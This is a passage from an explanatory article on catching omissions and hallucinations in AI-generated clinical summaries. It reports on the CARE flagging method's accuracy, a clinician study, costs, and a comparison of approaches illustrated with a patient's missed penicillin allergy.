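| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 3.7 | 15.2 (29%) | 5.7% | 12% |
| Hospital notes | 115 | 2.3 | 71.4 (62%) | 10.4% | 63% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 1.0 | 122.4 (72%) | 7.4% | 56% |
| Private discharge records | 359 | 8.1 | 235.8 (66%) | 9.1% | 94% |

Hallucination flags are few enough to check, and they caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinations GPT-5 had labelled. Omission flags are practical for short sources. In one test conversation, a clinician would have had to read 6 of 38 turns to find both omissions. For long records, the reader would have to reread most of the source and would usually still miss something. Most omission flags on long records are probably false alarms, since GPT-5 labelled only 15% of the sentences in a sample of 16 hospital records as omissions.

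Checking whether the summary already conveys a sentence reduces the number of flagged sentences to review. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) calibrates importance alone to decide which source sentences a summary must keep. When the CARE researchers adapted that approach to flag omissions, it flagged 57% of the sentences in doctor–patient conversations, almost twice as many as CARE, because it included important sentences that the summary already covered.

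Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, tried an earlier version of CARE in 75 reviews. They found 50.4% of the omissions without flags. With flags, their own highlights covered 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. That figure rises to 79.0% if every correct flag is counted, whether or not the clinician acted on it. Reviews with flags took no longer. GPT-5 then checked 70 of the edited summaries, and by its count editing had reduced omissions by about 12 points with or without flags. The study is good evidence that flags can point to missing facts, but not that they lead to more complete summaries.

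Summarising and judging one document cost from $0.003 for radiology findings to $0.87 for discharge records. Calibration on 100 documents cost between $0.58 and $114, not counting any labelling by clinicians.

### Who decides, and what the reader sees

| | Instruction | Selection | Warning flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the balance | The user, with each request | Whoever sets the weights and the budget | Whoever sets the acceptable miss rates; the reader then decides about each flag |
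| Does the reader learn that something is missing? | No | No | Yes, if CARE flags it |
| Basis for judging importance | Key facts from human summaries, during training | Word overlap with the source | A model's judgement, calibrated on labels guided by human summaries |
| Extra work for each summary | None | Eleven more drafts, and checks on every candidate sentence | Repeated judgements of every sentence, and the reader's time |

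If the summary of Ms Hale's visit omits her allergy, a doctor who asked for a complete summary has no reason to suspect the omission, and neither does a doctor reading a summary assembled from well-supported sentences. A flag would show the doctor the sentence about penicillin in the record, much as the fact-by-fact checks described earlier identify the missing fact. But in a long hospital record, that sentence might be one of 70 flagged.

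Warning flags also let a doctor overrule the system when it flags something unimportant, such as the wedding, but the doctor cannot tell whether a flag is missing without rereading the record. Calibrating the flags on clinicians' labels, as Bedi and colleagues suggest, would bring them closer to what clinicians consider important, though the hospital would still have to decide which clinicians should supply the labels.
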